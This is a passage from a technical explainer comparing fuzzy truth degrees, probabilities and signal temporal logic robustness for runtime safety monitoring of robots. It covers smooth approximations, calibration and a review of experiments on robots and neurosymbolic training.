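The three semantics gave these same degrees to run B and to the robot that never lined up with its charger. A monitor can therefore compute the min-max and Łukasiewicz values of a plain "always" or "eventually" over crisp statements and report them as the ends of a range guaranteed to contain the probability, however the moments depend on each other.

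Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove that for any number of events, the limits cannot be tightened if every combination of true and false is logically possible. They also show that the Łukasiewicz values may not be consistent with one another as probabilities. For example, if three events each have probability 0.5, the Łukasiewicz "and" gives every pair probability 0, so no two of the events could happen together. But three events that exclude one another cannot each have probability 0.5, because the total would be 1.5. Gilio and Sanfilippo find that, for three events, the minimum and the product never cause this problem.

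### Why no t-norm computes probabilities in general

*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces the long dispute over fuzzy logic to a confusion between degrees of truth and degrees of belief. Degrees of truth are usually compositional, meaning that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Degrees of belief, which include probabilities, cannot be compositional. For example, if "clear" has probability 0.5, so does "not clear", but "clear and clear" has probability 0.5 while "clear and not clear" has probability 0. Both statements combine 0.5 with 0.5, so no single operation can compute the probability of an "and" statement from the probabilities of its parts.

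Product semantics avoids this problem only if the inputs are independent and each reading enters the calculation once. In the docking rule, "G (battery low → F docked)", one docking can satisfy the requirement for many earlier low-battery moments, so the same reading enters many times. Suppose the battery is certainly low at ten moments, and the robot can dock only at the tenth, with probability 0.5. The rule holds exactly when the robot docks, so its probability is 0.5. Product semantics gives 0.5 at each of the ten moments and multiplies them, which gives about 0.001. The error is smaller in the earlier three-moment example, where the product degree was 0.78 and the exact probability, treating the six inputs as independent, is 0.81.

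The exact calculation needs an automaton whose states record what the rule still requires. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) uses the rule that if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step. For the first image, a network gives "tired" probability 0.8 and "blocked" probability 0.3. The probability that neither condition holds is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so with probability 0.86 the car must not be going fast in the next image. The network gives "fast" probability 0.3 in that image, so the rule is broken with probability 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258 and intact with probability 0.742.

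In general, the program stores the probability of being in each state of the automaton and updates it after every image. It adds probabilities over different histories instead of multiplying the results of overlapping subformulas, so it counts each docking correctly. For the driving rule, this method and product semantics both give 0.742, because each reading enters the calculation only once.

Manginas and colleagues trained their system and an earlier fuzzy one to classify sequences of noisy images, using only labels for whether each whole sequence followed a pattern. On the most complex pattern, with 30 images per sequence, their system reached 97% accuracy and the fuzzy system 50%, which is no better than guessing. But the fuzzy system also used an automaton, whose size can in the worst case be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Andreoni and colleagues instead evaluate the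 formula directly, and they report accuracy on a par with probabilistic methods and better scaling. Both comparisons concern training, so they don't show which score would give a better alarm.

"Exact" here describes the logic, not the inputs. Manginas and colleagues multiply the probabilities of different propositions in an image, and of different images in a sequence, as if all were independent, but successive camera frames rarely are. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in all ten frames is one in ten billion. If the detector instead misses the same tenth of people every time, the chance is 10%. Assuming independence can therefore greatly understate the risk of missing someone in every frame.

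### When to use which

A truth degree is appropriate when a vague word is applied to known facts, such as whether a robot 1.4 m away is "clear", while a probability is appropriate when a crisp statement depends on uncertain facts, such as whether a camera has caught a person behind a pillar. In the power-cut example of Frigeri and colleagues, a probability of 0.038 that there will be a cut tomorrow is mildly reassuring, but a truth degree of 0.038 for "the number of cuts will be low" means there will be many.

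A robot often has to handle degrees of truth and probabilities together. Suppose the nearest person is at 1.4 m with probability 0.9, where "clear" has degree 0.9, and at 0.6 m with probability 0.1, where "clear" has degree 0.1. The average degree of "clear" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.7 even though there is a one-in-ten chance that the person is dangerously close. It is better to keep degrees and probabilities separate and calculate the probability that "clear" has degree at least 0.7. That probability is 0.9, and an engineer can decide whether it is high enough. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) suggests why this works. It describes fuzzy logic as a replacement for true-or-false semantics, and probabilistic logic as an extra layer on top of those semantics. The threshold turns the fuzzy formula back into a true-or-false statement, to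 which the probability layer can then apply.

Recognised activities are the hardest case. The usual approach in process mining is to assume that each recorded event was one activity and treat the scores as the probabilities of the candidates. Donadello and colleagues object that a video segment may show several activities at once, each with its own intensity. The robot and the person can both be holding the piece, one firmly and the other lightly, so there is no single correct activity to be uncertain about. On their reading, the score measures how much of the activity took place.

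The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish that a network's scores measure intensity. Donadello and colleagues assume that they do, and their test measured the software's speed on synthetic data. Yes-or-no training labels include no examples of holding something to degree 0.2. A score of 0.2 from a network trained on them may mean that the person is lightly touching the piece, or that the video doesn't show whether they are touching it. If the activity were "a hand is in the gripper", that uncertainty would call for an immediate stop. An engineer who wants graded scores should train the network on graded labels, such as measurements of grip force.

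### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single number also cannot distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace it with an "opinion", which consists of a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u that add up to 1, plus a base rate a, the probability to assume without any evidence. From r observations in favour of a statement and s against, and with the usual setting for a yes-or-no question, they compute:

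- b = r / (r + s + 2)
- d = s / (r + s + 2)
- u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected probability of the statement is b + a × u. With a base rate a of 0.5 and no observations, u is 1 and the expected probability is 0.5. With eight observations for the statement and eight against it, the expected probability is still 0.5, but b and d are both 0.444 and u is only 0.111. A cautious robot might look again in the first case and slow down in the second.

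In Subjective LTL, "always" and "eventually" combine the opinions from successive moments with a fusion operator that the engineer chooses. The monitor stops as soon as the combined opinion crosses a threshold, which refutes "always" or satisfies "eventually". In one of the synthetic examples, the opinion that the situation is safe stays strong for a long time, then drops suddenly and recovers, as it might after a brief misclassification. With a belief threshold of 0.8, two of the three fusion operators leave "always safe" satisfied, and the third refutes it.

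Herd and colleagues present this as a way to match the monitor to how critical the property is. Cumulative fusion, one of the two tolerant operators, in effect adds up the counts of evidence. If each moment supplies one observation, pulling belief below 0.8 takes nine bad observations after 40 good ones and nineteen after 80. The longer the robot has behaved well, the more evidence of danger the monitor needs. Their "always" is therefore far from the usual one, in which a t-norm never lets good moments make up for a bad one.

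The threshold rule also affects whether missing evidence counts as a violation. In the examples, "always" fails when belief is too low, so a blocked camera that supplies no evidence could count as a violation. If "always" failed only when disbelief was high, the blocked camera would not raise an alarm. Herd and colleagues leave that choice to the application. They have not yet tried the logic on the output of a real system, and it has no "until" operator. The extra numbers would not help with the person in dark clothing either, because an overconfident network would supply a strong belief and little uncertainty.

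### Calibrating the scores

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the statement turns out to be true. Of all the frames where "clear" scores 0.9, the robot should be clear in about 90%. *Confidence over Time* (2026) applies temporal logic to the confidence of language models at successive steps of their reasoning, and uses two standard measures of calibration. Expected calibration error groups predictions with similar scores and averages the gap between score and success rate. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If "clear" scores 0.9 in 1,000 frames but is true in only 700, the gap is 0.2 and the Brier score is 0.25. Lowering the score to 0.7 would close the gap and reduce the Brier score to 0.21.

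Calibration supports reading a score as a probability, but it does not show whether the score is a good truth degree. An engineer would check the network's degree for "clear" by comparing it with the degree calculated from a measured distance.

Calibrating each frame does not guarantee calibration over a whole run, either. If ten frames are each right 90% of the time, the probability that all ten are right can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, by the Fréchet bounds. Recent work on monitors therefore also calibrates over whole runs. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results for calibration at a random time and over complete episodes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) takes the worst score from each calibration run, counting only frames where the statement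 is true, and uses conformal prediction to set its threshold from those scores.

Taking one score per run avoids assuming that frames are independent. The runs must still be exchangeable with the robot's later runs, so the guarantee for a threshold set in a well-lit corridor does not extend to the same corridor at night.

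## How does a truth degree differ from a safety margin in signal temporal logic?

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic proposed in 2004, grades a run by a margin instead of a truth degree. Engineers use it widely to monitor and control physical systems, whose signals are quantities such as distance, speed and temperature. An atomic proposition in STL compares a signal with a threshold, as in "the nearest person is at least 1 m away", and the temporal operators usually carry a time interval. The margin, which researchers call robustness, follows these rules:

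| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| signal ≥ c | signal − c |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| G φ | the smallest value of φ in the interval |
| F φ | the largest value of φ in the interval |

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 1 m from people. Its readings of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.45 m give margins of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.45 m. "Always clear" then has robustness 0.3 m and "eventually clear" has 0.45 m.

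### What the sign guarantees

If the robustness is positive, the run meets the crisp specification, and if it is negative, the run violates it. This holds for atomic propositions because their robustness is computed by subtraction, and every rule in the table preserves it. For example, if the smallest margin in an interval is positive, all the margins are, so φ holds throughout. If the smallest margin is negative, φ fails at the moment it occurs.

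A robustness of exactly 0 does not show whether a signal meets its specification. At 1 m, "at least 1 m away" is true and "more than 1 m away" is false, but both have margin 0. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* therefore states the guarantee only for strictly positive and strictly negative values. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) write in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* that a signal meets a specification if and only if its robustness is positive. This is slightly too strong, because their atomic propositions use "at least" and so hold at margin 0.

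The size of the margin also matters. If every reading changes by less than 0.3 m, the smallest margin also changes by less than 0.3 m. So if the robustness is 0.3 m and the distance sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m at every reading, the true distances at those readings also met the 1 m limit.

### Turning margins into degrees

Adding 0.5 to the margins 0.4, 0.3 and 0.45 gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the degrees used since the first section. Adding 0.5 to the robustness of "always clear" gives 0.8, its min-max degree. For margins beyond half a metre in either direction, the conversion also has to cut off at 0 and 1:

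h(m) = min(1, max(0, m + 0.5)).

It makes no difference whether a monitor converts each margin first or only the final result, because an increasing map commutes with minimum and maximum. To prove this, let h be any function that never falls as its input rises, and let x ≤ y. Then h(x) ≤ h(y), so

- min(h(x), h(y)) = h(x) = h(min(x, y))
- max(h(x), h(y)) = h(y) = h(max(x, y))

Repeating the step covers longer lists and nested operators. With no time limit, "always" takes the greatest lower bound of the readings, which might not equal any single reading, so h must also be continuous in that case.

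Negation needs one more condition, h(−m) = 1 − h(m), which holds if the slope is centred on the required distance. If "clear" instead rose from 0 at 0.8 m to 1 at 1.8 m, a robot at 1.3 m would be clear to degree 0.5 and not clear to degree 0.5. But its margin for "not clear" is −0.3 m, which that slope converts to 0 rather than 0.5.

With a centred slope, the min-max degree keeps the sign guarantee. A degree above 0.5 means that the run meets the crisp specification, and one below 0.5 means that the run violates it. A degree of 0 or 1 does not determine the margin, because the slope is flat there and different margins give the same degree.

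Under the other two semantics, the order of the steps can change the result. The next table combines degrees of 0.9 and 0.8 with "and", using the earlier S-shaped curve, 3x² − 2x³, as the increasing map.

| | Min-max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then apply the curve | 0.896 | 0.809 | 0.784 |
| Apply the curve, then combine | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.868 |

Some maps, such as squaring, do commute with the product, since x²y² = (xy)². But a product or Łukasiewicz degree is not in general a rescaled margin. Run B, which stayed at 1.4 m for ten readings, has a robustness of 0.4 m for "always clear", but its product degree is 0.349 and its Łukasiewicz degree is 0, both below 0.5. For a plain "always", a product or Łukasiewicz degree above 0.5 still proves that the robot kept its distance, because no t-norm exceeds the minimum, but a degree below 0.5 doesn't show whether it did.

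### Units or a common scale

An engineer can compare a margin of 0.3 m directly with a braking distance or a sensor's error, but has to look up the slope used to compute a truth degree of 0.8 before interpreting it in the same way.

The advantage disappears when a formula combines unlike quantities. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* gives the example of a robot whose position must be above 5, on a scale from 0 to 10, and whose battery must be above 30%. At position 6 with 80% charge, the margins are 1 and 50, so the robustness of the combined requirement is the smaller margin, 1. It would be 1 at any charge from 31% to 100%.

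The choice of units can also decide which requirement determines the robustness value. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must stay at least 2,000 mm from a wall while the temperature stays at or above 18 degrees. A robustness of −20 could mean that the robot is 2 cm too close or that the room is 20 degrees too cold. The sign is still reliable, because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change it, but the size has no clear physical meaning.

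The usual remedy is to divide each signal by its operating range. If position and battery both run from −1 to 1, and the margin is half the distance from the threshold, the margins become 0.1 for position and 0.5 for the battery. At 31% charge, the battery's margin would be 0.01, and it would now determine the result. Grover and colleagues object that rescaling requires knowledge of the application. Truth degrees require the same knowledge, since someone has to choose each slope. With either method, someone has to decide how much clearance is equivalent to one per cent of battery charge, and a sensor's range is a poor guide to how dangerous a given margin is.

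### The complaint about a single moment

The robustness of "always" depends only on the lowest reading, so it has the same weakness as the min-max degree in the earlier comparison of runs A and B. In cumulative-time STL, the robustness may depend on a different reading, but it is still the margin of a single reading.

This also causes trouble for software that plans a robot's movements by gradually raising the robustness. At each step, the software calculates only how to improve the worst moment, and the direction of the step can change abruptly when another moment becomes the worst.

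Averaging the margins would take every reading into account, but a plain average loses the sign guarantee. If a robot has a margin of 0.4 m at nine readings and −0.5 m at the tenth, the average is 0.31 m, even though the robot came within half a metre of someone.

### Smooth approximations

Planning and training software often replaces the maximum of n margins a₁, …, aₙ with the log-sum-exp function:

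(1/k) ln(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₙ)).

Negating the margins and the result gives the smooth minimum. The smooth maximum is never below the true maximum, and the smooth minimum is never above the true minimum. The error is at most ln(n)/k in both cases, so a larger k makes the approximation more accurate.

Such errors can reverse the sign of the score. With k = 10 and ten margins of −0.1, the smooth "eventually" is 0.13, although the condition never held. With ten margins of 0.1, the smooth "always" is −0.13, although the condition held throughout. The errors also grow with the number of readings, somewhat as shortfalls do under the product. A robot that stays at 1.4 m gets a negative score for "always clear" from the 55th reading on.

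Another common choice is a weighted average, in which each margin a has the weight e^(k·a):

(a₁e^(k·a₁) + … + aₙe^(k·aₙ)) / (e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₙ)).

A weighted average can't exceed the largest value, so using one to approximate the maximum is safe for "eventually". The matching approximation of the minimum, with weights e^(−k·a), is unsafe for "always" because it can exceed the smallest value. For margins of 1 and −0.1 with k = 1, it gives 0.17, which is positive even though the second reading is a violation. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) warns that this error can make a learned formula appear to fit a signal that violates it, and proposes a modified weighting to avoid this.

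Gilpin and colleagues use log-sum-exp for the minimum and the weighted average for the maximum, because neither overestimates the exact value. If "not" is applied only to atomic propositions, the score never exceeds the exact robustness, so a positive score proves that the run meets the specification. A run that meets the specification can still get a negative score. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) gets the same one-sided guarantee for "or" by subtracting the largest possible error, ln(2)/k, from the log-sum-exp maximum of two values.

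*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) lists all four ways of pairing the two smooth minimums with the two smooth maximums. The reverse of Gilpin and colleagues' pair gives a score that is never below the exact robustness, so a negative score proves a violation.

A monitor rarely needs these smooth approximations, since it doesn't compute gradients and the exact minimum and maximum are quick to compute. According to *STLCG++* (2025), which describes a library for using STL in optimisation, people who train neural networks commonly increase the accuracy of the approximation towards the end of training. *ScanSTL* (2026) keeps its smooth functions separate from its exact evaluator. Its fast method for "until" relies on the distributive law, which the smooth functions don't satisfy, so it offers a smooth "until" only as a slower reference version.

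### Averages that keep the sign

Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness uses every reading and still keeps the sign guarantee, because it checks the signs of the margins before averaging. For "always", the score is the geometric mean described earlier if all margins are positive, and otherwise the average of the negative parts. The formula for "eventually" mirrors this one. If any margin is positive, the score is the average of the positive parts, with the other margins counted as 0.

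Four margins of 0.5 and one of 0.1 then give "always" a score of 0.41, while five margins of 0.1 give 0.1. The minimum is 0.1 in both cases. The robot with nine margins of 0.4 and one of −0.5 gets a score of −0.05, which has the right sign. But averaging still dilutes a single bad moment, and "and" dilutes a violated requirement in the same way. If a robot completely violates one of ten requirements, with a margin of −1, and meets the other nine, the score is only −0.1.

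*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* tests the score on a simulated planning task. A robot had to visit one region within its first five steps and a second region within the next five. The researchers made one plan by maximising log-sum-exp robustness and another by maximising the new score, then added random noise to the robot's commands in 100 simulations. The first plan failed 58% of the time and the second 41%. The first plan reached the centre of each region at a single step, while the second stayed for two steps in one region and three in the other, so the robot could miss a region at one step and still visit it at another.

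That evidence comes from a planning task with only "eventually" requirements, where a longer stay helps, so it doesn't show that the score would give better alarms. The paper also interprets a high score for "eventually" as meaning "as early as possible", but the formula ignores the order of the readings, so an early arrival raises the score only because it leaves time for a longer stay.

In *Temporal Logic as Filtering*, Rodionova, Bartocci and colleagues (2015) use a different kind of average. They start from crisp propositions and treat "eventually" as a filter, which engineers use to smooth a signal by sliding a window along it. The ordinary operator takes the maximum over the window. Replacing the maximum with a weighted sum gives the share of the window in which the proposition holds, so "eventually" scores 0.5 if the proposition holds at two of four moments. Tapering the weights at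 the window's edges makes the score less sensitive to small timing errors.

Rodionova and colleagues keep the ordinary values of 0 and 1 for "always" when the proposition is crisp, so they have to give up the rule that "always" equals "not eventually not". Under that rule, "always" would be the share of good moments, as "eventually" is, and a run with one violation in ten readings would score 0.9. With their definitions, in discrete time, a score above 0 proves that the run meets the formula and a score of 0 proves that it doesn't. In continuous time, "eventually" can score 0 even though it is true, because a condition that holds only for an instant takes up none of the window's duration. The scores don't measure how badly a run fails, which Rodionova and colleagues leave for later work.

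| Score | Does a positive value prove that the run meets the specification? | Does a negative value prove a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum and maximum | Yes | Yes |
| Plain average | No | No |
| Log-sum-exp for both | No | No |
| Log-sum-exp minimum, weighted-average maximum | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering | Yes | Never negative; 0 proves a violation only in discrete time |

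### Preferred paths

A fixed threshold is awkward when the acceptable deviation changes along the route. Being 40 cm off course may be normal in a wide corridor but dangerous in a narrow passage. Grover and colleagues therefore replace thresholds with fuzzy paths, which specify an ideal position and a spread at each moment. The score is the number of standard deviations between the robot's position and the ideal one.

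In one of their examples, the robot drifts from 1 to 2 units away from the ideal path while the permitted spread shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. Its distance score rises from 2 to 8. The designer can use the worst moment, which gives 8 for the whole run, or average the score over time, which gives about 4.3.

Formulas combine paths with "or", "until" and an operator for following one path after another, but the logic has no "not", "and" or "always". A score of 0 means a perfect match and larger scores are worse, so the score, unlike a safety margin, has no sign to separate acceptable runs from violations. Applying e^(−x) to the score would turn it into a truth degree. The worst-moment version would then behave like a min-max "always", and the accumulated version like a product that weights each moment by its duration.

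Grover and colleagues leave hard safety limits to a logic such as STL. They suggest checking the limits first and setting the distance to infinity if the run breaks one, so that a graceful path cannot make up for a collision.

The paper's experiments demonstrate learning formulas from recorded paths. A program groups paths that start alike, fits an ideal path and a spread to each group, and starts a new path where the recordings diverge. It recovers sensible formulas in five examples, including one for a route to a coffee machine that avoids an obstacle. The paper reports no error rates and doesn't test the logic as a monitor.

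For comparison, Grover and colleagues gave an existing STL learning tool 20 paths around an obstacle. With one template, the tool produced a formula that none of the paths satisfied, because it required the robot to be in two separate boxes at the same time. The template also allowed formulas that the paths could have satisfied, so the failure is better evidence of a flaw in the tool than of a limit of STL.

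### Thresholds that depend on the run

STL also requires the designer to fix every threshold in advance, a limit that signal first-order logic addresses. Suppose that after a disturbance a signal must settle within 10 time units, at any level, and then stay within 0.5 of that level for 8 units. Writing this as a formula requires the quantifier "there is some level", which ordinary STL lacks.

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* gives this logic its first general robustness measure. "There is" takes the highest robustness over all permitted levels and times, just as "eventually" takes the highest over time. For the settling rule, robustness is 0.5 minus half the signal's range in its steadiest 8-unit window. In the paper's example, the signal varies from 1.75 to 3 in that window, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Lowering the peak and raising the troughs by 0.125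 each would repair the run. The sign guarantee and the conversion to min-max degrees still hold because the measure uses only differences, changes of sign, maxima and least upper bounds.

The experiments measured how long a prototype monitor takes to process each new piece of a signal. They used 100 simulated flights of a delivery drone among eight other drones and 100 of a simplified F-16 fighter jet.

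| | Time between readings | Average processing time per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Drone: speed, smoothness and separation together | 0.1 s | 0.021 s |
| F-16: safe altitude | 0.033 s | 0.002 s |
| F-16: recovery from low altitude | 0.033 s | 0.210 s |
| F-16: altitude, airspeed and recovery together | 0.033 s | 0.532 s |

The recovery rule requires a jet that drops below 500 m to climb to at least 700 m within 10 seconds and stay there for another 10. The monitor must store more than 600 readings to check this rule. According to the paper, this makes it too slow for control but fast enough for warnings. That seems optimistic for a continuous stream, because processing each reading takes about six times as long as the interval between readings. After one minute of flight, the monitor's results would be more than five minutes late. The prototype is written in Python, so a faster implementation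 might close the gap.

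## What have tests on robots and learned models shown?

Lamine and Kabanza tested their fuzzy temporal logic on physical robots in 2000. They programmed Pioneers, which are small wheeled research robots, to fetch a ball, and wrote formulas for faults such as losing the target or stalling. A temporal formula suits stalls because a long series of zero-speed readings suggests that the robot is stuck much more strongly than a single reading does. They ran each of three control programs 30 times.

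| Program | Failures in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 20 |
| Monitor | 22 |
| Monitor with noise filter | 15 |

The differences are small for so few runs. If each failure is one failed run and all the programs had the same underlying failure rate, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more failures between two sets of 30 runs about 30% of the time, and seven or more about 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the failure rate from two thirds to a half, at the usual 5% significance level, Lamine and Kabanza would have needed about 140 runs of each program.

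The robots also had no recovery behaviour, so an alarm could not prevent a run from failing. Lamine and Kabanza did not count false alarms separately, and some of the 22 failures may be runs in which the monitor mistook noise for a fault. If so, the filter may have reduced false alarms without making the robots any better at fetching the ball. The researchers also planted some of the faults, so the tests show that the formulas could describe faults they had in mind, but not how often the monitor would catch faults that arise in normal use.

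A filter could matter a great deal to a min-max monitor, because a single false 0 brings "always" down to 0. If each reading has an independent 1% chance of being a false 0, the chance of at least one in 100 readings is 63%. The filter described earlier, which discards the highest and lowest of the last four readings, lets the degree fall only if two false 0s occur within four successive readings. Over the same 100 readings, the chance of that is about 3%. Real sensor faults often come in bursts, however, and the filter would then help much less.

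### A speed test on random logs

Donadello and colleagues measured how quickly a program can evaluate min-max formulas over large collections of recorded runs. They filled the logs with random truth degrees and ran the evaluation on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. These are the times for runs of 3,000 events:

| Formula | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| F a | 0.33 s | 8.3 s |
| G a | 0.35 s | 8.3 s |
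| a U b | 0.94 s | 21.3 s |
| (a U b) and G (a → X b) and G (b → X c) | 2.2 s | 32.2 s |

At ten readings a second, 3,000 readings cover five minutes, so the larger collection corresponds to almost a year of continuous operation by one robot. The program checked "always" over all of it in about eight seconds. Donadello and colleagues say the running time grows linearly, but checking "always" on ten times as many runs took about 24 times as long. Even so, the largest log had 300 million events, while they say the standard benchmark logs in process mining have no more than about a million.

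The test could not show whether the degrees were useful, because random logs contain no real violations. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of 3,000 is on average about 0.0003, so "always a" would be close to 0 on almost every run.

A speed test can also miss errors in the program. The algorithm that Donadello and colleagues print for "φ until ψ" starts at the last moment with the smaller of the degrees of φ and ψ. Their definition uses only the degree of ψ there, because φ has to hold only before ψ does. Suppose that at three successive moments a robot is slow to degrees 1, 1 and 0 and docked to degrees 0, 0 and 1. "Slow until docked" has degree 1 by the definition and 0 by the printed algorithm. Testing on a few small examples with known answers would have revealed this error, which also affects crisp runs.

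### Learning to recognise images from one label per sequence

The largest experiments with fuzzy LTL have used it for training. In an August 2026 study, Andreoni and colleagues trained networks to recognise images without labels for the individual images. They labelled only whether each whole sequence of images obeyed a temporal rule.

Each sequence had three parallel streams of images, either handwritten digits or items of clothing. One rule was that whenever the first stream shows class 0, the second must show class 1 then or later. A network scored every image for each class, the fuzzy formula turned the scores into a degree of truth for the rule, and the training algorithm adjusted the network to bring that degree closer to the label. Andreoni and colleagues made the task harder by joining up to four rules with "and", with each rule adding two classes. The sequences were 2 to 10 steps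 long.

The results below are averages over two sets of rules, two kinds of images and ten training runs of each.

| Accuracy | 2 classes | 4 classes | 6 classes | 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, product | 99.9% | 97.7% | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| Images, Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 64.0% | 49.2% | 37.6% |
| Images, min-max | 99.9% | 62.2% | 32.1% | 19.9% |
| Sequences, product | 99.9% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
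| Sequences, Łukasiewicz | 96.6% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Sequences, min-max | 99.9% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 86.2% |

With eight equally common classes, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the min-max networks had learned little about the images. With four classes, some min-max and Łukasiewicz networks came close to full accuracy, while many others got stuck at much lower levels. Their success depended heavily on the random starting point. The product networks varied little between training runs.

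The gap between image accuracy in the last two columns and the matching sequence accuracy is worrying for a monitor. The min-max networks with eight classes gave the right verdict on 86.2% of sequences but recognised only a fifth of the images. One possible reason is an imbalance in the sequences. Andreoni and colleagues note that for most of their rule templates, the share of random sequences that satisfy the rule drifts towards 0 or 1 as sequences get longer, and they chose the rules for a separate test on long sequences to avoid this. If the short sequences were unbalanced, a network could score well by usually giving the more common verdict. Someone who tested a monitor only on its final verdicts might then approve one that misidentified most images.

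### Which moments receive a learning signal

The training algorithm improves a network by calculating how much the result would change if each score changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and a score with a gradient of 0 receives no correction. For the delivery robot's three readings, the gradients of "G_2 clear" are:

| | Reading of 0.9 | Reading of 0.8 | Reading of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
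| Product | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.72 |
| Min-max | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under product semantics, the gradient for each reading is the product of the other readings, so it is nonzero unless one of the others is 0. Under min-max semantics, only the lowest reading has a nonzero gradient. Łukasiewicz semantics gives every reading the same gradient, but that gradient is zero if the readings' shortfalls from 1 add up to more than 1.

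Nested formulas have the same problem. The earlier three-moment example of "G (a → F b)" has six inputs, the degrees of a and b at each moment. The min-max result of 0.7 comes entirely from b at the last moment, so only that input receives a signal. All six inputs receive one under product semantics, but none does under Łukasiewicz semantics, because every implication has already reached 1. If this sequence were labeled as breaking the rule, the Łukasiewicz network would be completely wrong and would receive no signal to correct it.

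Middling scores are common early in training, and they sharpen the contrast between the Łukasiewicz and product degrees. Suppose a network gives "clear" a score of about 0.5 at ten moments, and the label says that "always clear" is true. The Łukasiewicz degree is 0, with no gradient. The product degree is about 0.001, and its gradient with respect to each score is only about 0.002. But Andreoni and colleagues train with cross-entropy, which for a true label penalises the network by −ln v, where v is the degree of the formula. If v is a product of scores, the gradient of −ln v with respect to a score x is −1/x. The logarithm therefore cancels the shrinking of the product, and each score of 0.5 gets a gradient of −2 however long the sequence is.

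### Direct evaluation against automata

Andreoni and colleagues also compared their product version with two methods that first convert the rule into an automaton. One was the probabilistic system of Manginas and colleagues, and the other a fuzzy automaton. On the short sequences with eight classes, the average image accuracies of the three methods were within two percentage points of one another. Differences appeared on longer sequences. With eight classes and 200 steps, the results were:

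| | Formula evaluated directly | Fuzzy automaton | Probabilistic automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images recognised | 95.6% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| Sequences judged correctly | 94.7% | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Time in the logic per pass through the training data | 1.57 s | 23.8 s | 32.6 s |

With a simpler rule and four classes, all three methods were correct on about 97.5% of the 200-step sequences. However, the logic took only 0.008 seconds per pass in the direct method, compared with 3.7 and 5.9 seconds in the two automaton methods. These times exclude building the automaton, so they understate the difference. Andreoni and colleagues do not yet know why the direct method is more accurate on the hardest task, and they suggest comparing the gradients that each method sends back to the network.

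In the earlier test by Manginas and colleagues, their system reached 97% on the hardest pattern, while the fuzzy automaton reached 50%. Andreoni and colleagues used a later version of the fuzzy automaton, with a different training loss and different scaling of the automaton's states, and it kept up with the probabilistic system on most tasks. The earlier 50% may therefore be due more to the first implementation than to fuzzy logic.

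Ordinary neural networks without any temporal formula did not learn to recognise the images, so the formula supplied information that the sequence labels alone did not. But the sequences were artificial, and most formulas were simple combinations of standard templates. Andreoni and colleagues know of no set of real recordings, large enough for their needs, that labels whether each run obeys such a formula.

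### Why the best training semantics may make a poor alarm

In these experiments, a sequence passed if its degree was at least 0.5. The accuracy figures therefore measure only pass-or-fail verdicts, and do not show whether a sequence with degree 0.6 was any better than one with degree 0.4. They also weight missed violations and false alarms equally, which few people would accept for a robot working near them.

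The 0.5 cut-off is hard to meet under product semantics, which multiplies the scores of all the moments together. If a network correctly judged each of 200 moments to be clear but scored each one 0.99, "always clear" would get 0.134 and the run would fail. Training with crisp labels therefore pushes the network's scores towards 0 and 1. This improves the verdicts but makes the scores less useful as degrees, because a robot at 1.4 m and one at 3 m may both score nearly 1.

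Min-max semantics takes its degree of truth from a single reading. This makes it hard to train with but useful in an alarm, because an engineer can look up the moment of that reading and check what the camera saw. Under product semantics, every moment affects the degree. That helps a training algorithm, but an engineer may be unable to trace a low score to a particular cause.

A designer can use different semantics for training and monitoring. For example, a network trained under product semantics could supply the scores for a min-max monitor. Andreoni and colleagues compare only systems that use one semantics throughout, so their figures do not show how well such a combination would work. A test of it would need runs with known violations and separate counts of missed violations and false alarms.

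### Monitoring by comparing images

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* introduced Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) in May 2026. ETL does not require training a detector for each proposition. A pretrained network turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. To define "the gripper is empty", an engineer supplies reference pictures of an empty gripper. The proposition is true when the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold.
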